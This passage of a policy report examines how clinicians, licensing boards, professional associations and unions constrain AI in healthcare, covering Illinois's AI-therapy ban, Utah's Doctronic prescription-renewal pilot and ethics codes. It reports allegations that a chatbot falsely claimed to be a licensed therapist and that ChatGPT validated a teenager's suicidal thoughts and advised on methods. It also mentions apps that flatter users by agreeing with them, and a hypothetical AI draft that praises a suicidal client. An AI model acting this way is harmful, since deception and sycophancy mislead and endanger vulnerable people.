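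The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The California committee also describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT validated the suicidal thoughts of 16-year-old Adam Raine and advised him on methods before he died. In a more recent case, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment. These are allegations, and they cannot show how common such harm is.

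The Illinois law probably bans a character that claims to be a therapist, but probably doesn't ban ChatGPT. Ash's argument that the law removes a specialized app while leaving general chatbots available is correct, but it doesn't show that Ash was safe. The Act may have made some Ash users less safe if they moved to a general chatbot, or helped them if they found a therapist or a friend to talk to, but nobody appears to have measured what they did.

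The law's supporters reject the idea that a chatbot is better than nothing. Hillman told Newsday that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but he called offering a bot to people with serious problems because of a workforce shortage "such a privileged position". He worries that poorer patients would get software while others kept their therapists. An employer or insurer could also use the software as a reason not to hire more clinicians. That danger seems greater when a health plan chooses the chatbot for its members than when a person downloads one because nobody else is available at night.

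Treto argued that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, told MindSite News (*AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*) that a chatbot cannot replace someone who can "question and challenge" a client as well as validate her. Therabot's results are some evidence that software can treat people, but many commercial apps try to keep users engaged by agreeing with them, which Therabot's designers tried to avoid.

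Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association took a position between the two sides, saying that chatbots with a scientific basis, expert input and human monitoring could help people before they reached a crisis, but that companies were not yet selling such products. She wanted federal rules on marketing, addictive design and the reporting of suicidal thoughts, and she doubted that any state could stop people from confiding in chatbots.

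Supporters of the Illinois law told Newsday that they were open to changing it. An amendment could follow SB 903 and allow FDA-approved chatbots, or let a licensed therapist supervise a chatbot in a registered trial. Either change would loosen the ban for products with good evidence and keep it for the rest.

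## Medical boards and AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah made an exception to its licensing laws to let Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state announced the program on January 6, 2026. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved program in the country in which AI could legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. Utah's medical board had no part in approving it.

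### A waiver in exchange for supervision

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's legislature did not rewrite its law for Doctronic, but in 2024 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time, in return for safeguards and regular reports. The head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign off on the suspension, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

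The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, more than two months before the announcement. Its terms appear in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For 12 months, the division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if its software renews only listed drugs and follows an agreed procedure. The division also promises not to discipline a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber on the renewals and has no direct contact with the patient.

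In return, Doctronic has to tell users they are dealing with AI, report to the office every month, and disclose any complaint or injury it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. All other state and federal laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a man's prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has run out. He opens a free account, proves his identity through an outside verification company, and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national network with records of filled prescriptions. If those records show a newer prescription at a different dose, a doctor takes over.

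Otherwise he answers the chatbot's questions about why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, as well as about his other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to his pharmacy. If the case is complicated or his answers conflict, a doctor licensed in Utah decides. He can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from AI. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician in person or by video.

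The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The original list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and statins. It also included metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. Doctors normally use blood tests to check on patients who take either drug, although the office has said that the list leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not his test results, so the software may have to rely on the results he reports.

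The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterward. From then on, they check a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score it must reach to move to the next phase. The FDA did set such thresholds for Sedasys, the sedation machine.

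### What the medical board could do

Unlike many medical boards, Utah's only advises the agency that licenses doctors, the Division of Professional Licensing. The division had already signed the agreement when, on April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the program only once patients could use it. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the dose is still right. Without that check, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

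The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board served "in an advisory capacity". They also suggested that the members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting, and invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future pilots. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave his own summary in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026): "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

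The state refused mainly because a doctor still approved every renewal. That was a good answer to fears of immediate harm, but the board was also objecting to what the agreement allowed later. The board's complaint about consultation is also persuasive. The agreement includes Doctronic's proposal, which promised to share performance results with the board, so both parties had expected the board to take an interest.

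However, the board described how doctors should handle refills. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each one. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The software could therefore miss things a careful doctor would catch and still do no worse than a doctor rushing through requests.

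Other groups supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, endorsed the board's call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The American Medical Association warned that removing doctors' input "poses serious risks", according to The Gentle Light, a news site.

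*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, raised the concern that even a safe renewal could cause a patient to miss some preventive care. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and at the visit they check for other problems. The doctor would also lose a paid visit.

### What the early results show

When the pilot began, Doctronic advertised that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. The figure comes from a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, and the study did not test whether the software could detect when a long-term drug was no longer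 suitable.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and agreement rose to 97 percent when approval by either doctor was counted. The software sent the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, which reviewers judged correct in 69 percent of those cases and overly cautious in the rest.

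The 91 percent figure is the better measure of agreement because the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The AI office has told the board that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. Testing that claim properly would require two doctors to review the same random sample of cases independently.

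The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its software had collected. Their agreement is evidence that the software draws reasonable conclusions from a patient's answers. It can't show whether the patient forgot to mention something that a full medical record might have revealed, such as a failing kidney.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said disagreements between the software and doctors carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, which the office judged to pose little danger to ordinary users.

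This record is reassuring but short. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 80. Doctors also approved each renewal, so they would have caught some of the software's mistakes before those mistakes reached patients.

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because many of its referrals to doctors had been unnecessary. This change would spare patients a delay, but the first phase's results would no longer fully describe the software in use.

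The office acknowledged on its status page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either. The benefits could be substantial, because all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of medicine may stop taking it. Doctronic plans to measure how quickly patients get renewals, but a fast renewal helps a patient's health only if they would otherwise have missed doses.

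### What the state changed

The board could not stop the pilot, but some of its members' objections led to changes. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned particular drugs on the list. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the software would have to ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. Patients on these drugs would also need a doctor's visit at about 90 days and up-to-date blood tests. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, lists the removal of one drug and clearer procedures for others among the pilot's improvements.

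The office did not require Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record, though it acknowledged that records matter most in treating chronic disease, the pilot's focus. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people with the most to gain. The office instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse. This is a reasonable compromise for an experiment, but the office justified it partly by noting that doctors reviewed every renewal, a safeguard that ends with the first phase.

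The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the cap lifted for claims over renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice suits. The agreement provides for malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, but courts have yet to settle how to divide responsibility between software and clinicians.

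### When no doctor makes the decision

Medical boards usually deal with AI through the doctor who uses it. In April 2024, their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted the guidance *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under its main principle, a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the patient's care whether she follows or rejects the software's recommendation, and she should be able to explain her choice. The guidance is not binding, but a board can hold doctors to much the same requirements under its ordinary standards of conduct.

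The principle works well when software assists a doctor. Suppose software drafts a renewal of levothyroxine and a doctor signs it without noticing that the last blood test showed the dose was too high. The board can ask her why she signed without needing to understand the software, and it can restrict her license if she routinely approves drafts without checking them. Because she could lose her livelihood, she has a strong reason to check.

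In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the principle still works, because a doctor approves each renewal. In the second phase, a doctor reviews decisions after they have reached the pharmacy and is responsible only for how well she reviews them. In the third phase, 90 to 95 percent of renewals will not be seen by a doctor. If the software renews the wrong dose of levothyroxine in one of those cases, the licensing division will have nobody to question about the decision, because it has promised not to discipline the named prescriber and Doctronic's software has no license that it could suspend.

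If Utah had kept the named prescriber responsible, that doctor would have had to answer for thousands of decisions she never saw, and few doctors would agree to that. The pharmacist is the last professional to handle the prescription. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, raises the question of how the pharmacist's own legal responsibility applies when AI has made the decision.

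The state can still cancel the agreement, which would hurt Doctronic more than most fines. Patients can sue only after an injury, and they would have to show that the renewal caused it. Neither remedy replaces a licensing board's ability to investigate one careless doctor and leave the rest alone.

### More pilots and proposals to license AI

Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months after the partnership began. By then, the AI office had set up a joint working group with the medical board and ordered an independent evaluation. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but by early December the state did not appear to have announced whether it had granted one.

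Meanwhile Utah expanded the program. It gave Legion Health a similar waiver for renewals of psychiatric medication, and in October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. One of them lets Nolla Health's AI write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices starting at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The one-year pilot covers only mild-to-moderate acne.

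According to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the new pilots have outside evaluators from the start, which corrects one of the main weaknesses of the Doctronic trial. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the program. The AI office had earlier asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 further proposals.

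Waivers are temporary, so Utah will eventually need a permanent rule. One idea in its presentation to the board is to license AI somewhat as states license doctors. The FDA would evaluate how the software was trained, the state would monitor the software through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could then take action against it. Regulators could suspend the software's license, but that would immediately cut off every patient who used it.

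Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the product.

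Doctronic has state permission, but its executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. They regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, while some experts think it is a medical device that needs federal review. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

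## What professional ethics codes ask, and whom they bind

In Utah's pilot, the licensing division promised not to discipline the doctor named on prescription renewals that software approves alone. Elsewhere, clinicians are still responsible for how they use AI, and their professional associations write many of the rules. Five associations cover most of the professions in these disputes: the American Psychological Association, the American Counseling Association, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), the American Nurses Association and the American Medical Association.

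### Old codes and new guidance

Each association can enforce the standards in its code of ethics against its members, but it generally cannot enforce the guidance or policy it has published on AI. Three of the codes are older than ChatGPT, so most of what the associations have written about AI is in the guidance and policies.

| Association | Code of ethics | Main texts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | 2002, amended in 2010 and 2016 | Guidance, 2025 |
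| American Counseling Association | 2014 | Recommendations; a draft code, 2026 |
| NASW | Last revised in 2021 | Guidance for clinical social workers, 2026 |
| American Nurses Association | 2025 | Position statement, 2022 |
| American Medical Association | Last full overhaul in 2016, with later additions | Policy statements since 2018; principles, 2023 |

The professional associations for psychologists, counselors and social workers have all been revising their ethics codes. The American Psychological Association's December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), has a section of standards on technology and lists AI among the areas the code covers. Delegates of the social workers' association, NASW, were due to vote on an amended code on November 18, 2026, according to its *Current and Future Actions*. The American Counseling Association withdrew its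 draft for more work after a public comment period and promised a final version for the fall, according to the web page for its *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). By early December, none of the three appeared to have announced that a new code was in force.

Only 80 people had engaged with the counselors' draft ethics code by the time of the association's conference, according to *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), an appeal from PCA, another counseling group, to its members.

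Even the new codes may leave much about AI to separate documents. The counselors' association plans to shorten its code and cover AI and other fast-moving subjects in guidelines it can change "nimbly", according to Lynn Linde, who oversees professional practice there. She described the plan in *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), an article from NBCC, the board that certifies counselors. NASW says a group revising the social workers' code has also recommended supplemental guidance on AI. Separate guidance makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it could leave the associations with less to enforce. The psychologists' draft describes that association's guidelines as "not enforceable".

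### What the texts require

The next table compares the requirements. It includes the counselors' 2026 draft because it covers AI in more detail than the 2014 code, although the final wording may differ.

| Text | Competence | Consent | Confidentiality | Responsibility for AI output | Replacing a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists: 2002 code and 2025 guidance | Stay competent in the tools used | Tell clients about AI | Protect clients' data | Check tools and keep a person in charge | AI supports professional judgment and does not replace it |
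| Counselors: 2014 code | Train before using software that interprets tests | Explain the role of technology | Explain its limits | Answer for test results even if software scored them | No specific rule |
| Counselors: 2026 draft | Learn the technical, ethical and legal issues | Disclose AI, get consent and offer an alternative | Use encryption; turn AI off if a client asks | Verify diagnostic information and notes | Technology should not replace counseling |
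| Social workers: 2021 code | Have the skills to use technology | Get consent before services begin; help those who decline find an alternative | Safeguard electronic records and messages | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Nurses: 2022 statement | Understand AI well enough to question it | Be ready to answer patients' questions | Help patients understand how devices use their data | The nurse stays accountable | AI adds to nurses' skill and does not replace it |
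| Doctors: AI policies | Know a tool's risks and limits | Disclose AI that directly affects care | Developers and users must protect data | Liability should fall on whoever can best prevent harm | People must intervene at set points in clinical decisions |

The codes have a good deal in common. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025) combines four of them, all but the nurses' code, into one framework with five headings: consent, avoiding harm, confidentiality, fairness and accountability. None of the headings covers whether software may take over a clinician's work, which is what unions and hospitals mostly argue about.

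Most of the texts are strictest about consent. The technology section of the American Counseling Association's draft *ACA Code of Ethics* requires counselors to tell clients whenever they use AI in counseling, and to provide another option to anyone who declines. A counselor could not drop a client for refusing AI note-taking, and she would have to find time to write the notes herself even if her clinic had stopped giving staff time for it.

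Ethics codes made clinicians responsible for their use of a machine's output before generative AI existed. The American Counseling Association's *2014 ACA Code of Ethics* makes counselors responsible for how they score and interpret tests, whether they do it themselves or "use technology or other services". The psychologists' 2002 code has a similar rule. Both professions faced this question when companies began selling computer-written reports on personality tests, and their answer extends easily to a diagnosis that a chatbot suggests.

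The American Medical Association, by contrast, has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for the system's failures and carry insurance for them. This policy would protect doctors from lawsuits, so self-interest explains it well. It would also give developers a financial reason to be careful, which they would lack if only doctors were liable.

The counselors' draft has the plainest wording on replacement: "Technology applications should not replace counseling services." The sentence covers all technology, so nobody would have to prove that a product was AI. Where the draft does refer to AI, the American Counseling Association defines it to include "automation", which would probably cover a fixed scoring rule such as the one in Kaiser's e-visit. But "should" leaves room for exceptions, and the draft does not specify when a helpful app becomes a replacement.

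The social workers' code has no such rule. Its standards on clients, in NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, cover technology at length but do not mention AI. The 2021 revision was mainly about self-care and cultural competence, judging by NASW's *Highlighted Revisions to the Code of Ethics* (2021). In a more recent NASW guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, Galvan (2026) tells clinical social workers that AI systems have no license to make therapeutic decisions and cannot replace the clinician's own voice.

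### How a code acquires force

An association can investigate a complaint against a member and, at worst, expel her. The counselors' 2014 code serves as the basis for such complaints, and NASW (2017) also describes its standards as a basis for "adjudication." Expulsion can embarrass a clinician, and she may lose referrals, but she keeps her license, and expulsion is no threat to the many clinicians who never joined.

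A licensing board can enforce a professional association's ethics code against non-members if it has written the code into its own rules, as many state psychology and counseling boards have. The psychologists' draft code acknowledges that boards may then impose their own penalties on non-members, and that the association does not control how boards interpret the code. A psychologist who doesn't belong to the association can therefore lose her license for violating its code. But a board that has adopted a particular edition may have to amend its regulations before it can enforce the next one, so new standards on AI could take years to apply to non-members in some states.

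The code can also matter in a malpractice suit. The client has to show that the therapist fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful therapist would have done in the same situation. She usually needs an expert witness, who may cite the code as evidence of that standard. The associations try to limit this use. The psychologists' draft "is not intended to be a basis for civil liability", and the counselors' 2014 code states that a breach is not necessarily a violation of the law. A court may still let a jury hear about the code, but the client would also have to prove that the breach caused her injury.

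Guidance can influence a lawsuit in the same way. If most psychologists check AI-written notes because their association advised it, one who doesn't will find it harder to defend herself. The advice would then have some legal effect even though the association can't enforce it.

### An order to send replies unread

Suppose a counselor works for a company that offers counseling by text message. To shorten the wait for answers, her manager tells her to send AI-drafted replies without reading them. One evening a client writes that he has stopped taking his antidepressant and given away his dog. Giving away something precious can be a warning sign of suicide, but the AI drafts a reply congratulating him on simplifying his life, and she sends it unread under her name.

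The 2014 code covers most of this situation, though it doesn't mention chatbots. The counselor's primary responsibility is her client's welfare, and she must act to avoid harming him. She must also explain what role technology plays in his counseling. If she told him that nobody would read his messages or the replies, he might well leave.

The code also requires her to alert her employer to bad policies and try to change them from inside the organization. If that fails and a policy may harm clients, she must take further action, such as reporting the company to a licensing or accrediting body, or resigning.

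The draft's section on technology makes counselors responsible for verifying the diagnostic information and notes that software produces, but it has no equivalent rule for messages to clients. A complaint about the unread replies would have to rely on the broader statement that technology should not replace counseling, or on the client's lack of consent. The association could fix this by adding messages to the list of things a counselor must check.

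If a counselor obeys a manager's order and the client comes to harm, her licensing board can discipline her, and having followed the order is a weak defense. If she refuses, the company may fire her. The 2014 code forbids counselors to dismiss an employee who has acted responsibly in exposing an improper policy. The association could therefore act against a clinical director who was a member, but not against a chief executive who had never been a counselor.

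Other rules would help her more. If her union contract had an override clause, she could file a grievance. In Illinois, she could tell her manager that the order was illegal, because the state's ban on AI therapy forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. The American Medical Association's 2019 policy would hold an organization liable if it required the use of AI in a way that kept clinicians from preventing harm. That would fit her case well, but the policy is a lobbying position written for doctors, and courts don't have to follow it.

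### Clinicians who don't choose the software

The counselor's difficulty is common, because ethics codes apply to individual clinicians, most of whom do not choose their employer's software. In preliminary results from a national survey of 860 practicing social workers, the Moritz Center at the University of Texas at Austin found that 63 percent used AI at work. Only 24 percent considered themselves key decision-makers in how their organizations adopted it, and 30 percent said their department had no plan for adopting it.

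The final survey, by the Moritz Center (2026), had 1,179 respondents, and the share who used AI stayed at nearly two-thirds. They used it mostly for letters, reports and other documents, and asked for clearer ethical guidance, more training and stronger protections for clients. The center recruited respondents through NASW, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true share of users could be lower. This probably had less effect on the results about who makes decisions.

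University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) describes a smaller study in which the "vast majority" of the social workers who responded said their agencies also provided little guidance and had few policies on AI. Some said AI had given them new ideas or let them see more patients, while others worried about confidentiality and about chatbots replacing clinicians.

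Codes have even less effect on software companies, which can sell a therapy chatbot without employing a member of any professional association. Lloyd (2026) points out in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* that a chatbot has no licensing board, supervisor or code of ethics to answer to, and no duty to protect anyone. A code also can't help a person who confides in a chatbot at home, because no clinician is involved. NASW's chapters in Illinois and Nevada responded by promoting state laws.

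### The psychologists' appeal to the trade regulator

In December 2024, the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asking it to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. Early in 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Evans, made the case to the agency in person, citing two lawsuits over teenagers who had used Character.AI. He argued that the platform's supposed therapists reinforced users' beliefs when a trained clinician would have challenged them, and that a human therapist who gave such answers could lose their license.

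The argument got around the limits of the code. The association had no authority over Character.AI, but the FTC can pursue false claims to a professional qualification as ordinary consumer deception, whether a person or a program makes them. The FTC would not have to decide what counts as therapy, the question that has troubled companies in Illinois.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, how they created and approved characters, and how they made money from users' attention. The order was for a study, which can lead to enforcement but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

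It is hard to tell how much the psychologists contributed, because parents had sued, and state attorneys general and consumer groups were also pressing for action. Unlike the association's complaint, the inquiry concentrated on young people and companionship, but a false claim to be a psychologist can mislead an adult just as easily. California dealt with false claims more directly when it extended its rules on professional titles to AI.

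The association also issued two health advisories to the public in 2025, one in June on AI and adolescents and one in November on chatbots and wellness apps. In the second, it warned people not to rely on these tools in place of professional care. Unlike an ethics code, an advisory can reach someone who uses a chatbot without a clinician. But it works only if that person reads it and can get help elsewhere, and the shortage of therapists is one reason people turn to chatbots.

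### "Augmented intelligence" and the billing codes

The American Medical Association usually avoids the term "artificial intelligence". Its 2018 policy uses "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that software should add to a doctor's abilities, not replace them. The term fits the association's long-standing view that doctors should lead medical care, which it has also defended in disputes over nurse practitioners. The term is less useful as a description because it would hide the most important fact about software like Doctronic's, which will renew prescriptions without a doctor if the Utah pilot reaches its later phases.

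The association has more influence through doctors' billing codes. It owns Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the list of five-digit codes for medical services, and earns licensing fees from it. Federal rules make CPT the standard for doctors' electronic claims, so Medicare and private insurers both use it. The association's board appoints the panel that adds and revises codes, though insurers, hospitals and the federal government nominate some members.

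Without a billing code, a clinic has trouble billing separately for a new service, though a code does not guarantee payment because each insurer decides what to cover and how much to pay. A permanent code generally requires evidence that the service works and that doctors already use it widely. New products often start with a temporary code, which insurers are less likely to pay for. This protects insurers and patients from unproven products but makes it harder for new products to become widely used. A separate payment might have helped Sedasys, a sedation machine whose costs clinics had to absorb.

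The panel, which the doctors' own association runs, has accepted some software that works alone. In 2021 it added a code, 92229, for software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has signs of disease, such as damage from diabetes. The software replaces the eye specialist or other trained reader who would normally have interpreted the pictures.

CPT also sorts AI services into three groups. Assistive software detects something for the doctor to look at, augmentative software analyzes or measures it, and autonomous software draws a conclusion without the doctor's involvement. The billing categories therefore include autonomous AI, which the phrase "augmented intelligence" leaves out. The association's influence does not extend to services that patients pay for themselves, since a company that charges users a monthly subscription does not need a billing code.

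### The risk of refusing to use AI

A clinician can comply with nearly all of these rules by never using AI. But John Torous, the psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess who found current tools poorly tested, told NPR that refusing to use AI was no longer an option, because companies will release products anyway, some of them dangerous, and clinicians "won't know how to evaluate them". He expects hybrid care, in which therapists treat patients while chatbots help patients practice skills between sessions and report back. Illinois's ban would probably prevent much of this.

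*Refusing to Fall Behind* (Flaherty and Krishnan, 2026) goes further and argues that social workers have an ethical obligation to embrace AI, since it could improve diagnosis and give them better access to research. An obligation that strong would need better evidence than Torous himself thinks exists. His own argument requires less, since clinicians could learn to judge a product by testing it on invented cases, or by reviewing its work alongside a colleague's, before any patient depended on it. Some of Kaiser's striking therapists wanted something similar. Harimandir Khalsa, one of the remaining triage clinicians in Walnut Creek, wanted clinicians involved in deciding on the right level of care and did not ask for a ban.

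Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said that with so little regulation, the provider has to find out whether a tool is safe and effective. Galvan gives social workers much the same responsibility. But few therapists can evaluate a product on their own. Torous said that most small practices and community clinics lack the staff and expertise to run these systems, and a therapist who sees clients all day is unlikely to have time to measure an app's error rate.

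The psychologists' association has published guides to choosing AI tools and to evaluating AI note-takers, both listed in Alliant's *Helpful Links Regarding the Use of AI*. Such guides help a therapist ask a company the right questions, but she still has to trust the answers. The associations could help more by paying for independent tests of widely used products and publishing the results.

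## How much these constraints have changed

In two of the disputes so far, a new law led a company to withdraw its product from a state. Union contracts have mostly given clinicians the right to be told about software or to discuss it. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Its means | What it sought | What it got | How to enforce it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
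| Anesthesiologists' society | Testimony to the FDA | No approval for Sedasys | Refusal in 2010; approval with restrictions in 2013 | FDA conditions on use | Maker withdrew it in 2016, probably because of how insurers paid |
| South Carolina's optometrists | Lobbying | A ban on prescriptions based on online eye tests | A 2016 state law | Discipline of eye doctors | Company left; court upheld the law in 2026 |
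| University of California nurses | Bargaining | AI limits and a "Technology Despite Objection" provision | Protection for nurses' judgment; a committee role in choosing tools | Grievance | Contract runs until January 2030 |
| Montefiore nurses | A month-long strike | Limits on AI | An override clause; a duty to meet over lost staff | Grievance | Twelve jobs gone; no known ruling |
| Alliance unions at Kaiser | Joint bargaining | A role from "inception" | A task force that can recommend | Little beyond local contracts | No announced recommendation |
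| Kaiser's therapists | A one-day strike, complaints, bills | Triage by licensed clinicians; an AI clause | A state law on AI and licensed work; a city resolution | Licensing boards can go to court | No announced contract or ruling |
| Illinois social workers' association | Lobbying and drafting | A ban on AI therapy | The 2025 Act | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Ash shut out new users; no announced fine |
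| Utah's medical board | A letter to the state's AI office | Suspension of Doctronic's pilot | A working group; proposed changes to the drug list | None, since the board only advises | State approved more pilots |
| American Psychological Association | A complaint to the FTC | Action on chatbots that pose as therapists | An inquiry into companion chatbots | FTC action against deception | Companies had to hand over information |

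### Stopping, delaying, redesigning and compensating

Pressure from clinicians can stop or delay a use of AI, change how the tool works, or help the people who lose work to it.

The clearest cases of a use of AI being stopped came from the legislatures of South Carolina and Illinois. Each law applied statewide, so a company could not get around it by finding a more willing clinic. None of the union contracts in the table is known to have stopped a use. After nurses petitioned against software that rated their tone of voice, Kaiser ended its test of the software but never explained why. Sedasys was also discontinued, but probably for financial reasons.

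Sedasys is a better example of delay. The FDA approved it four years after an expert panel recommended approval, though the anesthesiologists' opposition was only one possible cause. In Utah, Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, but slow sign-ups could explain that as easily as the board's objections.

Utah's boards had more effect on the details of the pilot, because their members' questions led the AI office to propose changes to the drug list. A board that could not stop the program still influenced it in ways that could matter to patients, probably because its members named specific drugs and dangers. Earkick, by contrast, responded to the Illinois law by changing how it described its panda chatbot.

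Help for displaced clinicians has come almost entirely from older contract terms that don't mention AI, such as Montefiore's seniority rules and Kaiser's income security agreement. A union may therefore protect its members from the effects of AI more by strengthening its general layoff terms, which apply whatever the cause, than by adding an AI clause.

### Where the limits fail

Many of the rules depend on the meaning of "AI", which employers can dispute. The problem also arises in Germany, where *KI im Krankenhaus* (Ritter, 2025), a lawyer's presentation to Berlin's hospital association, lists several competing definitions. One covers software that solves problems with some independence, while a narrower one requires software that learns by itself and makes complex decisions from large amounts of data. Kaiser's e-visit, which appears to add up 15 answers, would not meet the narrower definition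 but might meet the broader one.

Unions can avoid the argument by writing "technology" instead, as Mount Sinai's contract does. But a hospital may then owe notice for every routine update, and a union that receives hundreds of notices may miss the important one. Lisa Kresge, who studies union contracts at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, says recent agreements are "becoming more specific", according to Technically's *Automation meets arbitration*. Many still refer to technology in general, but newer ones often set rules for particular tools. A rule that names a tool is easy to apply until the employer replaces that tool.

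Employers can also move the work to a vendor, as Montefiore did. The union then has to show that the employer's promise covers the contractor's software. The Illinois Act avoids this difficulty because it applies to whoever offers the therapy.

In other cases, clinicians don't know which tools their employer has. Kaiser's managers doubted they could list theirs. A right to information is of little use to a union that doesn't know what to ask about. Poor records also hurt the employer, since a hospital that can't list its tools can hardly show it gave notice of them all.

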